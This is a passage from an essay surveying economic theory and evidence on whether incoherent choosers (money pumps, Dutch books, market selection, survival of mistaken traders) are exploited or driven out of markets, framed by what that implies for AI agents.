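# Are incoherent choosers exploited or driven out of real markets? The evidence, and what it implies for AI agents

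## What an incoherent chooser is, and what it takes to exploit one

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice in economics. A chooser who follows it behaves as if every outcome had a number, its utility. They rank risky options by their probability-weighted average utility, p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …, where u₁, u₂, … are the utilities of an option's possible outcomes and p₁, p₂, … are their probabilities, and they take the highest-ranked option. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, lists four axioms on preferences that together imply the theory. Completeness means that the chooser can rank any two options, ties allowed. Transitivity means that if they rank X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, they rank X at least as high as Z. Independence means that mixing two options with the same probability of the same third option doesn't change how they rank the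 two. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability of it cannot be offset by something else.

An incoherent chooser is a person, firm or program whose choices violate these axioms, or whose probabilities violate the rules of probability that the weighted average requires. Philosophers and economists have long argued that others will take such a chooser's money trade by trade, or that coherent competitors will displace it. Some writers on AI safety extend the argument to AI agents (programs, here usually built on language models, that buy, sell or negotiate for someone) and conclude that capable agents will become coherent. If real markets often leave incoherent people and firms unharmed, that conclusion has less support, and an agent's deployer (the person or company that puts it to work and bears its losses) needs other reasons to expect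 coherence.

### Four ways to violate the theory

Most of the evidence concerns four kinds of violation. One is a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Gustafsson's example is a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in those cases she prefers less sugar for the sake of her diet. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because it is sweeter. No set of utilities can represent her preferences, because one lump would need a higher utility than two, two a higher utility than three, and three a higher utility than one.

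Reversing a plan is a form of inconsistency over time. In January, a saver prefers receiving 110 on 2 June to receiving 100 on 1 June. On 1 June she takes the 100, although she has learned nothing new since January. The four axioms restrict preferences at a single moment, so her preferences may satisfy them both in January and in June. They are inconsistent only if we treat the January saver and the June saver as one chooser, as economists usually do when they ask whether she has wasted money.

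Someone's probabilities can fail to add up to 1, as when they give 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. A chooser can also make a dominated choice, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the chooser cares about and better in none. An example is buying a tin of paint at the more expensive of two neighbouring shops, with both prices in view and no reason to favour either shop. When the other three violations cost a chooser money, they tend to do so by leading to a dominated choice, as the next two examples show.

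### Two worked examples

Suppose a chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, owns A, and will pay $1 for any swap to something it prefers. A trader offers C for A plus $1, and the chooser accepts because it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C plus $1, and after that A for B plus $1, and the chooser accepts both. It now owns A again and has $3 less. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle. This is a money pump, a sequence of trades that the chooser accepts willingly but that leaves it with its original goods and less money. In Gustafsson's example, a dean charges a new professor $20 for each swap in a cycle of three employment contracts. After three swaps, the professor has his original contract and $60 less.

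Charging a fee for each swap requires a further assumption. Someone could have cyclic preferences and still refuse to pay even a penny to swap, and then the money pump would not work. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that if someone strictly prefers X to Y, there is some payment small enough that they would still prefer X with the payment to Y without it.

The second example concerns beliefs. A chooser assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. It will therefore pay $0.60, a fair price by its own probabilities, for each of two tickets: one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The tickets cost $1.20 together and exactly one will pay out, so the chooser loses $0.20 whatever the weather. A set of bets like this, each acceptable to the chooser but together certain to lose money, is called a Dutch book. A smaller error produces a smaller loss. A supplement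 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology works through the same case with probabilities of 0.51 on each side, and the bettor pays $1.02 for a certain $1.

If the chooser had given 0.4 to each side, the trader would have bought the two tickets from it for 0.80 and collected 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem that if betting odds break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss for one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the odds obey the rules. The theorem does not determine which side loses. If someone had bought both rain tickets from the first chooser at its own price of 1.20, the chooser would have made a certain 0.20. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book".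 An incoherent bettor is sure to lose only against someone who correctly chooses whether to buy or sell each bet.

Economists also look for money pumps in shopping records, though usually no trader has actually exploited the shopper. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example with two goods. In one week the goods cost 1 and 2, and a consumer buys one unit of the first and two of the second, for 5. In another week the prices are 2 and 1, and she buys two of the first and one of the second, again for 5. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for 4. A trader who sold her the basket she wanted each week, and bought the other one at market prices, would end with the same stock and 2 more in cash, a fifth of the 10 she spent.

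In the next case from Lanier and colleagues, a consumer buys one unit of each good when both cost 1, and two of each when both cost 2. The same scheme again earns the trader 2, but that alone doesn't show that the consumer is incoherent. The goods may be festive ones, which people want more of at the time of year when prices are high. Lanier and colleagues separate the two cases by asking whether the trader makes money in every round. In the previous case he does, and no stable utility function fits the purchases. In the festive case he loses 2 in the first round and gains 4 in the second, and an ordinary utility function fits the purchases.

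### What a counterparty needs

In the sense that matters for markets, a counterparty exploits a chooser when it gains from a transaction that harms the chooser by the chooser's own standards. Both worked examples describe exploitation, but neither proves that an incoherent chooser will be exploited, or even that every incoherent chooser could be.

In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement they call maximal opportunism, which, judging by its name, is meant to exclude a chooser who stays safe merely by passing up good trades. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. They needed two further conditions to arrive at the textbook chooser, who ranks options consistently and follows the sure-thing principle (roughly, if you would prefer X to Y whether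 or not some event happens, you should prefer X before you find out).

An incoherent chooser can avoid exploitation. For example, a collector might be unable to rank a painting against a violin, even when $1 is added to either one, which violates completeness. A trader could offer him the violin for the painting, then offer the painting back for the violin plus a $1 fee. He would have no objection to either swap alone, but together they would leave him with the painting he started with and $1 poorer. If he follows a rule of never accepting anything worse than what he has already given up, he declines the second swap and keeps the violin, without going against any of his preferences.

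To take money from an incoherent chooser repeatedly, rather than once and by luck, someone needs all of the following:

- a stable pattern in the chooser's mistakes
- a counterparty who detects the pattern
- offers in the right order
- a chooser who neither looks ahead nor stops
- no rival offering better terms

The chooser's preferences must be stable enough for the trader to plan later sales. A professor who unpredictably prefers one contract on Monday and another on Tuesday is inconsistent, but the dean cannot plan a sale around him. Detecting incoherence is also harder than the examples suggest. The trader in the first example knows all three preferences at the outset, but a real trader would have to learn them, often by making offers that cost something. Some Dutch books are even harder to find because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, making them would require knowing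 a very complicated logical truth. The trader must also have the right item available at each step and offer the items in the right order, because the cycle works in only one direction. A trader who starts by offering B to the owner of A will be refused, because the owner prefers A.

The longest dispute is over choosers that look ahead. Suppose the chooser in the first example knows that exactly three offers are coming, and reasons backwards from the last. If it accepted the first two, it would hold B at the third and would pay to get A back. Accepting the second offer therefore means finishing with A and 3 poorer, while refusing it means keeping C at a total cost of 1. The chooser would prefer C to A even if they cost the same, so it will refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer then means finishing with C for 1, which is a trade it likes. It swaps once and stops, having paid only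 for something it wanted, even though its preferences are still cyclic.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, showed that this defence works against the standard pump but fails against a more persistent exploiter. Gustafsson answers the defence with a pump that collects its fee at the start. The owner of A may pay 1 now to keep A and receive no further offers. If she declines, the trader will offer her B for A, and if she declines that too, he will offer her C for A. She again reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take C over A. At the middle offer she is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the start, then, she is choosing between A less 1 and B. She prefers A to B by more than the fee, so she pays to keep what she already owns. If her preferences also stay the same when a penny is added to every option, Gustafsson can lengthen the scheme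 until she pays over $1,000,000.

This argument is hard to refute as a claim about rationality, because Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which the chooser pays for what she could have kept for free. It is much weaker as a forecast about markets, because the trader has to lay out the entire sequence beforehand and the chooser has to believe that the later offers will arrive, since expecting them is her only reason to pay.

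Stopping takes less thought than looking ahead. A chooser who notices that he owns A again and has 3 less can decline the next round, and a bettor can decline to bet. Defenders of the argument have tried to rule this out with a pump whose offers all come at once. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, replies that parallel objections apply to that pump, and that the chooser can still avoid exploitation without making his preferences coherent.

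Competition from rivals can also limit exploitation. If one trader earns 3 a round by charging 1 a swap, another can charge 0.50, and others can charge less still, until the fee barely covers the cost of making the swap. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a similar result for a competitive economy in which consumers may have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, including false ones. A monopolist could exploit some of these consumers, but in competitive equilibrium none of them takes part in a sequence of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, reached a similar view using a model in which rational arbitrageurs compete to trade with nonrational consumers. On one interpretation of the model, the overall effects of money pumps under competition are benign.

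Both results depend on effective competition, and trading is rarely free. An earlier version of Yariv and Laibson's *Safety in Markets* (2004) added transaction costs and found that Dutch books become plausible again, though only among people who mispredict their own future behaviour. If the saver knows in January that she will take the 100 in June, she can plan around it. Otherwise, she may pay to set up a plan and pay again to undo it. Some of that money may be wasted without enriching any counterparty, so she cannot recover it through competition among sellers.

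### Three things that look like incoherence

A desert dweller who assigns a probability of 0.9 to rain tomorrow and 0.1 to no rain is badly wrong but coherent, because his probabilities add up to 1. He will lose money on average if he bets against anyone who knows the climate, but no set of bets at his odds would make him lose whether or not it rains.

Inattention is harder to tell apart from incoherence, because it too can produce a dominated choice. A shopper who pays more for the same paint may not have looked at the second price. If she would always pick the cheaper one when shown both prices, her preferences are coherent and she only lacked information. Not looking may even have been sensible if looking takes effort. A purchase record alone is seldom enough to tell whether a buyer was inattentive or incoherent.

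Profiting from someone's weak bargaining position also falls outside exploitation as defined above, however unfair it may be. A tenant in a town with one landlord pays a high rent, but she prefers the flat at that rent to no flat, and would still prefer it next year, so the deal helps her by her own standards. Similarly, Gustafsson says the exploiter in a proper money pump may not rely on knowing something about what will happen that the chooser doesn't, because anyone can lose to a person who knows more.

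### Exploitation without elimination, and the reverse

People often claim both that incoherent choosers get exploited and that markets drive them out, but neither claim implies the other. A salaried professor who loses $60 to the dean every month can keep losing it until he retires, because his wages replace the money. The dean also gains more if the professor stays solvent than if he goes bankrupt.

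A chooser can also be driven out of a market without being exploited. A firm's managers might draw up a plan each spring and abandon it each autumn. Even if nobody notices the pattern or trades on it, the firm's costs are higher than its competitors', and it may eventually close. Similarly, an investor who spends too much of what he earns will hold a shrinking share of total wealth, even if he trades only at fair prices. The market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets shift wealth to traders with the most accurate beliefs until those traders set prices. It is about elimination, and it doesn't require anyone to exploit the traders who lose out.

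## The theory that markets remove traders with wrong beliefs

The selection argument entered modern economics as a claim about firms. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that "maximise profits" is useless advice to a manager who cannot foresee the future. Each action has a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap, so he cannot tell which action will earn the most. Alchian proposed that economists look at results and ignore motives. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, however their managers reached their decisions. Survivors only have to do better than their actual competitors, so they may still be bad at what they do.

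Alchian thought luck played a large part in who survives. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict that all the traffic will soon be on it, although no traveller had a reason to choose it. He also warned against treating long survival as proof of skill, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

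Milton Friedman, in *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953), used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits, which Alchian had wanted to do without. He argued that a business will prosper if its behaviour happens to match rational and informed maximisation, and will otherwise tend to lose resources and last only if someone outside adds more (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, 2008). On this view, economists may treat firms as if they maximised profits, whatever their managers have in mind. Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should assume selection itself, because it leads to maximisation only in certain circumstances.

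The version about traders, the market selection hypothesis, came later. Blume and Easley trace it to Paul Cootner (1964) and Eugene Fama (1965). In their conference draft *The Market Organism* (2006), they add that people often wrongly attribute it to Friedman. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, still credits Alchian and Friedman with first stating it. The two versions need separate evidence, since bad forecasters could keep their money even in an economy where badly run firms close quickly.

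### Complete markets and Arrow securities

The theorems about traders concern complete markets, in which people can bet on or insure against every possible future event. Economists usually describe such a market with Arrow securities, each of which pays 1 if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise, like the rain tickets in the Dutch book example above. Every other asset is a bundle of Arrow securities. For example, a share that will be worth 5 after rain and 2 after a dry day is equivalent to five rain tickets and two dry-day tickets. The share must cost the same as those tickets, or someone could buy whichever is cheaper, sell the other and keep the difference. The prices of Arrow securities therefore determine the prices of all other assets.

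Completeness matters for selection because it lets a trader who thinks a price is wrong bet against exactly that error. If some tickets don't exist, well-informed traders may be unable to bet against a mistaken trader, who may then survive.

### Why wealth follows Bayes' rule

Blume and Easley illustrate selection with a simple market. Each day is wet or dry, and the chance of rain is the same every day, regardless of past weather. All traders have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. They also share the same discount factor β, the weight a trader gives to tomorrow's utility relative to today's.

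Such a trader consumes a fraction 1 − β of his wealth each period and invests the rest. The fraction of the investment that he spends on rain tickets equals his probability of rain. If he thinks rain has a 0.6 chance, he puts 60% of the investment into rain tickets whatever their price, so the price affects only how many tickets he gets.

The price of the tickets follows from this rule. Let bᵢ be trader i's probability of rain and rᵢ his share of total wealth. Whatever the weather, the winning tickets must pay out exactly what the traders invested, so if they invest W in total, there must be W rain tickets. Trader i spends bᵢrᵢW on them. Adding up over all traders and dividing by the number of tickets gives the price of a rain ticket:

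q = b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …

This is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth.

If it rains, trader i has bᵢrᵢW/q winning tickets, and his share of wealth changes from rᵢ to rᵢbᵢ/q. If it stays dry, his share becomes rᵢ(1 − bᵢ)/(1 − q).

These formulas are Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose a forecaster is unsure which of several weather models is right, and gives model i the probability rᵢ. When it rains, she multiplies rᵢ by the probability of rain under that model and divides by her overall probability of rain, which gives rᵢbᵢ/q. The traders' wealth shares change exactly as her probabilities do, and the price of a rain ticket always equals her forecast.

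Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.5. Trader A believes it is 0.5, trader B believes it is 0.6, and each invests 100. A spends 50 on rain tickets and 50 on dry-day tickets, while B spends 60 on rain tickets and 40 on dry-day tickets. A rain ticket then costs 0.55 and a dry-day ticket 0.45. If it rains, B ends with about 109 and A with 91. If it stays dry, B ends with about 89 and A with 111.

Each wet day multiplies B's wealth relative to A's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each dry day by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. One day of each multiplies it by 0.96. Over many days about half are wet, so B's relative wealth falls by about 4% every two days and halves about every 34 days.

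That is only the trend, and luck can hide it for a long time. If A and B start with equal wealth, B is richer than A in about 30% of cases after 34 days and in about 3% after 340 days.

If every trader is wrong, the one whose belief is closest to the truth (on a measure defined below) ends up with all the wealth, and the price settles at his belief. Selection can therefore make prices worse. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.5. One trader believes it is 0.4 and owns a third of the wealth, and another believes it is 0.55 and owns two thirds. The price of a rain ticket starts at 0.5 because the two errors cancel, then moves towards 0.55 as the less accurate trader loses his money.

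Blume and Easley's *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), which they summarise in their later survey, assigned each trader a rule for how much to save and how to divide the savings among Arrow securities, without requiring that the rule come from any preferences. The market selects for the rule that gives its user's share of wealth the highest expected growth rate. One such rule is to save as large a fraction as anyone else and divide it in proportion to the true probabilities, which is how a trader with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs would divide his savings. If only one trader follows a rule this good, he eventually owns everything. But a rational trader with correct beliefs and a different utility function may choose a rule that makes his share of wealth grow more slowly, and can lose everything to traders whose rules are inconsistent with rationality.

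### The survival index

Alvaro Sandroni, in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved selection results for complete markets without assuming logarithmic utility. Their traders may also differ in patience. When the chances of each event stay the same from period to period, and so do the traders' beliefs, Blume and Easley's result depends on one number for each trader, the survival index:

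s = log β − Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/bₖ)

Here β is the trader's discount factor, pₖ is the true probability of event k, and bₖ is the trader's probability for it. The sum is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the trader's belief, which measures how wrong the belief is. It is zero if the belief is exactly right and positive otherwise. A trader vanishes if its share of consumption or wealth tends to zero, and survives otherwise. The theorem is that a trader vanishes, with probability 1, if any other trader has a higher index. If exactly one trader has the highest index, prices converge to that trader's beliefs.

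In Corollary 1 of *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley mistakenly wrote that prices converge to the beliefs of the trader with the "minimal" index. Their Theorem 2 requires "maximal", and the 2008 survey uses the correct word.

In the rain example, A's relative entropy is zero. B's is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204 with natural logarithms. The logarithm of B's relative wealth falls by this amount each round, on average. Dividing log 2 by 0.0204 gives the 34 rounds found above.

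The outcome can change if the traders differ in patience. Suppose A's discount factor is 0.95 and B's is 0.98. A's index is log 0.95, or about −0.0513, and B's is log 0.98 − 0.0204, or about −0.0406. B's index is higher, so B survives and A vanishes, although A knows the true chance and B never learns it. The price of a rain ticket converges to the wrong value, 0.6. B loses money on his bets but saves enough more than A to make up for it. A's consumption relative to B's halves about every 65 rounds.

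The table shows how the result depends on the size of B's error when A correctly believes the chance is 0.5. The third column assumes logarithmic utility and equal discount factors.

| B's probability of rain | Relative entropy per round | Rounds for B's relative wealth to halve | Discount factor above which B outlasts A, if A's is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | about 3,500 | 0.9502 |
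| 0.55 | 0.0050 | about 138 | 0.9548 |
| 0.60 | 0.0204 | about 34 | 0.9696 |
| 0.70 | 0.0872 | about 8 | none below 1 |

For small errors, relative entropy is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so halving an error makes selection about four times slower. Small errors therefore barely matter compared with ordinary differences in patience, but a large enough error drives B out however patient B is.

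Only traders with the highest index can survive, but when several tie for it, prices may never settle. Suppose two equally patient traders put the chance of rain at 0.4 and 0.6, and the true chance is 0.5. They are equally wrong, so neither has a lasting advantage. Each repeatedly comes close to owning everything and then loses most of it, so the price of a rain ticket keeps returning close to 0.4 and close to 0.6. Blume and Easley also show that with four or more possible events, a trader who ties for the highest index may still vanish.

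Traders who eventually learn the truth may still vanish. Blume and Easley show that when two equally patient Bayesians both learn the true probabilities in the end, the one who starts with more unknown quantities to estimate vanishes because she learns more slowly. Her losses shrink as she learns, though. With logarithmic utility, the wealth of a learner with one unknown quantity, relative to that of a trader who knew the truth from the start, falls roughly in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. Between round 100 and round 10,000 it falls by a factor of about ten. Trader B's relative wealth, by contrast, keeps halving every 34 rounds for as long as he believes the probability is 0.6.

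Sandroni's theorem for equally patient traders depends on a similar distinction. *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* (Beker, 2016) explains it with a coin that always lands heads. Suppose someone gives heads a probability of 1 − 1/t in period t. His forecasts of the next toss approach perfect accuracy, but he always gives zero probability to all remaining tosses landing heads, which is what will happen. Sandroni counts a trader as eventually accurate only if his probabilities for the whole future approach the true ones. If some traders meet that standard, they survive and all the others vanish.

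These theorems don't show that markets eliminate incoherent choosers, because every trader in their models maximises expected utility. B, like the desert dweller in the previous section, is coherent but wrong about the weather.

They also give little reason to expect coherent traders to forecast well. Blume and Easley prove that any sequence of one-period forecasts could come from a coherent trader who updates by Bayes' rule from some set of initial beliefs. An argument that market selection favors coherence therefore also has to show that incoherent traders invest or save worse than coherent ones. The 1992 result makes that harder to assume, because some of the rules that beat rational traders in that model were not rational themselves.

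### Why attitudes to risk drop out

In these theorems, a trader's caution doesn't affect whether he vanishes. It may help him last longer, since a cautious trader might lose less from his mistakes than a bold one.

The proof compares the traders' marginal utilities, meaning the extra utility each would get from a little more consumption. In a complete market, traders can buy consumption for any date and any history of events. Each of them buys until marginal utility, weighted by his discount factor and his probability for that history, is proportional to the price. Everyone faces the same prices, so after t rounds:

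(B's marginal utility)/(A's marginal utility) = constant × (β_A/β_B)ᵗ × (A's probability for the history so far)/(B's probability for it)

By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by t, converges to A's survival index minus B's. If A's index is higher, the ratio on the left grows without limit. The model limits how much the economy produces, and therefore how much A can consume, so A's marginal utility cannot fall to zero. B's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which means his consumption falls to zero.

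This holds for any utility function whose marginal utility falls as consumption rises and grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Attitudes to risk, which depend on how quickly marginal utility falls, affect only how fast B's consumption falls relative to A's. If A and B were both twice as risk-averse as traders with logarithmic utility, B's consumption relative to A's would halve about every 68 rounds instead of every 34.

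The result requires an upper limit on output. If the economy grows forever, A's marginal utility can also fall towards zero, at a speed that depends on A's attitude to risk, so the index must then include risk attitudes. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains that the result can also fail for people whose attitude to risk is separate from their willingness to move consumption between periods.

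Massari shows that the number of traders matters too. In his main example, an urn starts with one red and one white ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see the contents before every draw. Each unskilled trader always uses the same probability of red, but there are infinitely many of them, covering every value between 0 and 1. If everyone is less risk-averse than a trader with logarithmic utility, the unskilled group ends up with all the consumption. Whatever proportion of red the draws settle at, some unskilled trader believed in it from the start, and the unskilled as a group save more than the skilled. This is close to Alchian's example, in which enough travellers left Chicago for some of them to take the right road. Prices in Massari's model still become accurate, so accurate prices don't prove that the skilled traders survived.

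### How long selection takes

All the theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity. The 34 rounds in the rain example take about seven weeks of daily trading, but many errors that matter to investors are much harder to expose than an error about tomorrow's weather.

Suppose an investor overestimates an asset's average annual return by 2 percentage points, and annual returns have a standard deviation of 20 points. If returns are normally distributed, the relative entropy is the squared error divided by twice the variance, or 0.005 a year. If he and an investor with correct beliefs both have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, his wealth relative to the other investor's would halve about every 139 years. Trading more often wouldn't speed this up, because each day's price change provides very little information about the annual average.

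Models with realistic parameters support the same conclusion. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied an economy in which some investors are wrong about its average growth rate. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken investors' share of wealth shrinks toward zero, but Yan's calibrations showed that the process is "excessively slow". Yan's survival index combines accuracy, patience and risk aversion. The investor with the lowest index survives, whereas in Blume and Easley's convention the highest does. If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay far from the truth can come to dominate the market.

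## Models in which mistaken or incoherent traders survive

Every trader in the classic survival theorems maximises expected utility, so the theorems describe only selection for accuracy, in which wealth moves to whoever forecasts best. The argument about AI agents depends on selection for coherence, in which choosers lose wealth because they violate the axioms. Economists have studied the limits of selection for accuracy by changing the market and keeping the traders coherent. Less often, they have studied selection for coherence by giving some traders preferences or learning rules that expected utility theory doesn't allow. In both kinds of model, survival depends mostly on how much a trader saves, how much risk he takes and how quickly he learns.

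### Errors that nobody can bet against

Blume and Easley (2006) also showed that selection can fail in incomplete markets, where attitudes to risk can again affect who survives.

A trader with mistaken beliefs can survive if others cannot bet against him and his error makes him save more. Suppose two equally patient farmers lose their crops in wet years. A knows the chance of a wet year, and B overestimates it. If they could trade tickets that pay out in wet years, B would pay too much for them and gradually lose his wealth to A. If they have only a savings account, A cannot profit from B's error. B expects more bad years than A does, so he saves more, and his share of their wealth grows. If someone corrected his forecast, he would save less and lose this advantage. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, showed that traders with wrong beliefs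 can survive in incomplete markets whatever the traders' discount factors, and that correcting a trader's beliefs may end his survival.

Even when a bet exists, it may cost too much to place. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) lists the main obstacles: risk, the cost of selling borrowed shares, limits on borrowing and a shortage of capital. It describes a case that Lamont and Thaler studied. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm to the public and promised to give its own shareholders 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed at $95.06 on the first day, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $145, but it closed at $81.81. Buying Palm directly looks like a dominated choice, because a 3Com share cost less and came with the promise of more than one Palm share. The mispricing lasted about two months.

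### Noise traders who earn more

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models noise traders, who act on worthless signals that they believe are informative. The model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend r. The first always costs 1. The second is in fixed supply, so its price depends on demand. Investors buy when young and sell to the next generation when old. Noise traders make up a fraction μ of each generation, and they overestimate the second asset's future price by an amount that varies randomly between generations, with mean ρ* and variance σ². The rest are sophisticated investors, who know the true distribution of prices.

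The second asset would be riskless if everyone were sophisticated. When noise traders are pessimistic and its price falls below 1, sophisticated investors want to buy it. But they will have to sell to the next generation, whose noise traders may be even more pessimistic, so they buy too cautiously to bring the price back to 1.

De Long and colleagues calculated how much more noise traders earn on average than sophisticated investors:

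expected gap = ρ* − (1 + r)²(ρ*² + σ²)/(2γμσ²)

Here γ measures risk aversion. The first term is positive if noise traders are optimistic on average, because they then hold more of the risky asset and earn more of the reward for risk. The ρ*² term arises because their optimism raises the price they pay. The σ² in the numerator represents the loss Friedman had in mind, which noise traders incur by buying when other noise traders are buying and selling when they are selling. The σ² in the denominator has the opposite effect, because noise traders' erratic opinions make sophisticated investors afraid to bet against them.

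Noise traders can therefore earn more only if they are moderately optimistic. Pessimists and extreme optimists always earn less. Even moderate optimism helps only if γμσ exceeds (1 + r)², so there must be enough noise traders, their opinions must vary enough, and investors must dislike risk enough.

Noise traders end up richer on average than sophisticated investors, but their expected utility, judged by the true probabilities, is lower because they take more risk than the return justifies. This comes close to exploitation, since sophisticated investors are better off than they would be without noise traders.

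A higher average return doesn't guarantee survival either. De Long and colleagues warn that a few very rich noise traders could account for the high average while almost all the others become poor. Their model cannot track wealth over time, so they considered new investors who copy earlier ones. If newcomers copy whichever strategy recently earned more, noise traders take over when their initial share is above a threshold and effectively disappear when it is below. If the dividend is also uncertain and newcomers switch slowly enough, the expected long-run share of noise traders stays above zero. But if newcomers copy the strategy that gave more utility, which accounts for risk, noise traders' influence always declines.

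*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long and colleagues, 1991) tracks traders' wealth but assumes that noise traders don't affect prices. Under that assumption, noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary can come to own most of the wealth, with probability close to one.

Mistaken traders can survive because a rational investor doesn't usually try to make his wealth grow as fast as possible. Suppose shares return 6 percentage points a year more than a savings account, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The portfolio with the fastest long-run growth would borrow to hold 150% of its value in shares. A rational investor three times as risk-averse as someone with logarithmic utility holds only 50%, and his wealth typically grows 2.5 points a year faster than the savings account. An equally risk-averse investor who thinks the variance is half its true value holds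 100%, and his wealth typically grows 4 points faster than the savings account. At these rates, his wealth relative to the rational investor's doubles about every 46 years. He would take enough risk to fall behind only if he underestimated the variance more than fivefold.

### Optimists who outlast rational traders

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, which appeared in a journal in 2006, objected to the assumption that traders with little wealth have no effect on prices. They built a model in which prices respond to everyone's trades. A single share pays one dividend at a distant date T, and nobody consumes anything before then. Trader A knows how fast the expected dividend grows, and trader B overestimates its annual growth by e. They start with equal wealth and have the same constant relative risk aversion γ, where γ = 1 is logarithmic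 utility. If σ is the annual volatility of the dividend, their solution implies that for large T:

(1/T) × log(B's consumption/A's consumption) → (1/γ) × [(γ − 1)e − e²/(2σ²)]

The last term is the relative entropy from the previous section, which is the usual penalty for B's error. The term (γ − 1)e is his gain from optimism. His demand raises the price of consumption in good times relative to bad times. A responds by consuming less in good times, which include many likely outcomes, and more in bad times. B therefore outlasts A if his error lies between 0 and 2(γ − 1)σ².

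With logarithmic utility that range is empty, which is why the investor in the previous section who was 2 points too optimistic fell behind. If both traders have γ = 2 and volatility is again 20 points, then with the same error B's consumption relative to A's doubles with every 92 years added to T. He would outlast A with any overestimate below 8 points. A pessimist vanishes however small his error.

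This depends on nobody consuming before the end. In a later and more general paper, Kogan and colleagues found that selection holds if either the economy's output or traders' relative risk aversion is bounded, but that this result can't be extended much further. Outside those cases, survival depends on how forecast errors compare with attitudes to risk.

Kogan and colleagues also showed that a trader with almost no wealth can have a large effect on prices. In their simplest example, a share pays a dividend D between 0 and 1, and low dividends are unlikely. Everyone has logarithmic utility, and the share costs half as much as a bond that pays 1 for certain. A newcomer then arrives with about 0.3% of total wealth. He buys a claim that pays 99.9% of all output if D is below 0.001, a one-in-a-million event, and a fixed amount of about 0.001 otherwise. Everyone else would now be left with almost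 nothing if D were that low, so they will pay a great deal for assets that protect them in that case. The bond would still pay 1, while the share would pay almost nothing, so the share's price falls from half the bond's price to about a quarter of it.

Inaccurate traders can keep affecting prices long after they have lost nearly all their wealth. In one calibration, the economy runs for 400 years and a pessimist underestimates annual growth by 4.5 percentage points. By year 150, the rational trader almost certainly owns nearly everything. Yet across a wide range of conditions, the share's expected return per unit of risk is still about three times what it would be without the pessimist.

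### Traders who depart from expected utility

All the traders so far have had mistaken beliefs and coherent preferences. Three other models drop part of the standard theory of preferences.

Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, drops the assumption that lifetime utility is a discounted sum of each period's utility. He uses recursive preferences, which separate aversion to risk from aversion to uneven consumption over time. His two traders share these preferences but disagree about how fast the economy grows. Depending on the parameters, the more accurate trader may take over, both may survive, or either may take over, each with positive probability. Both can survive at plausible parameter values if they are more averse to risk than to uneven consumption. One reason is that a mistaken trader who has lost nearly everything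 faces prices that reflect the other trader's beliefs, and by his own beliefs those prices offer excellent returns. If he is willing enough to postpone consumption, he saves more and recovers.

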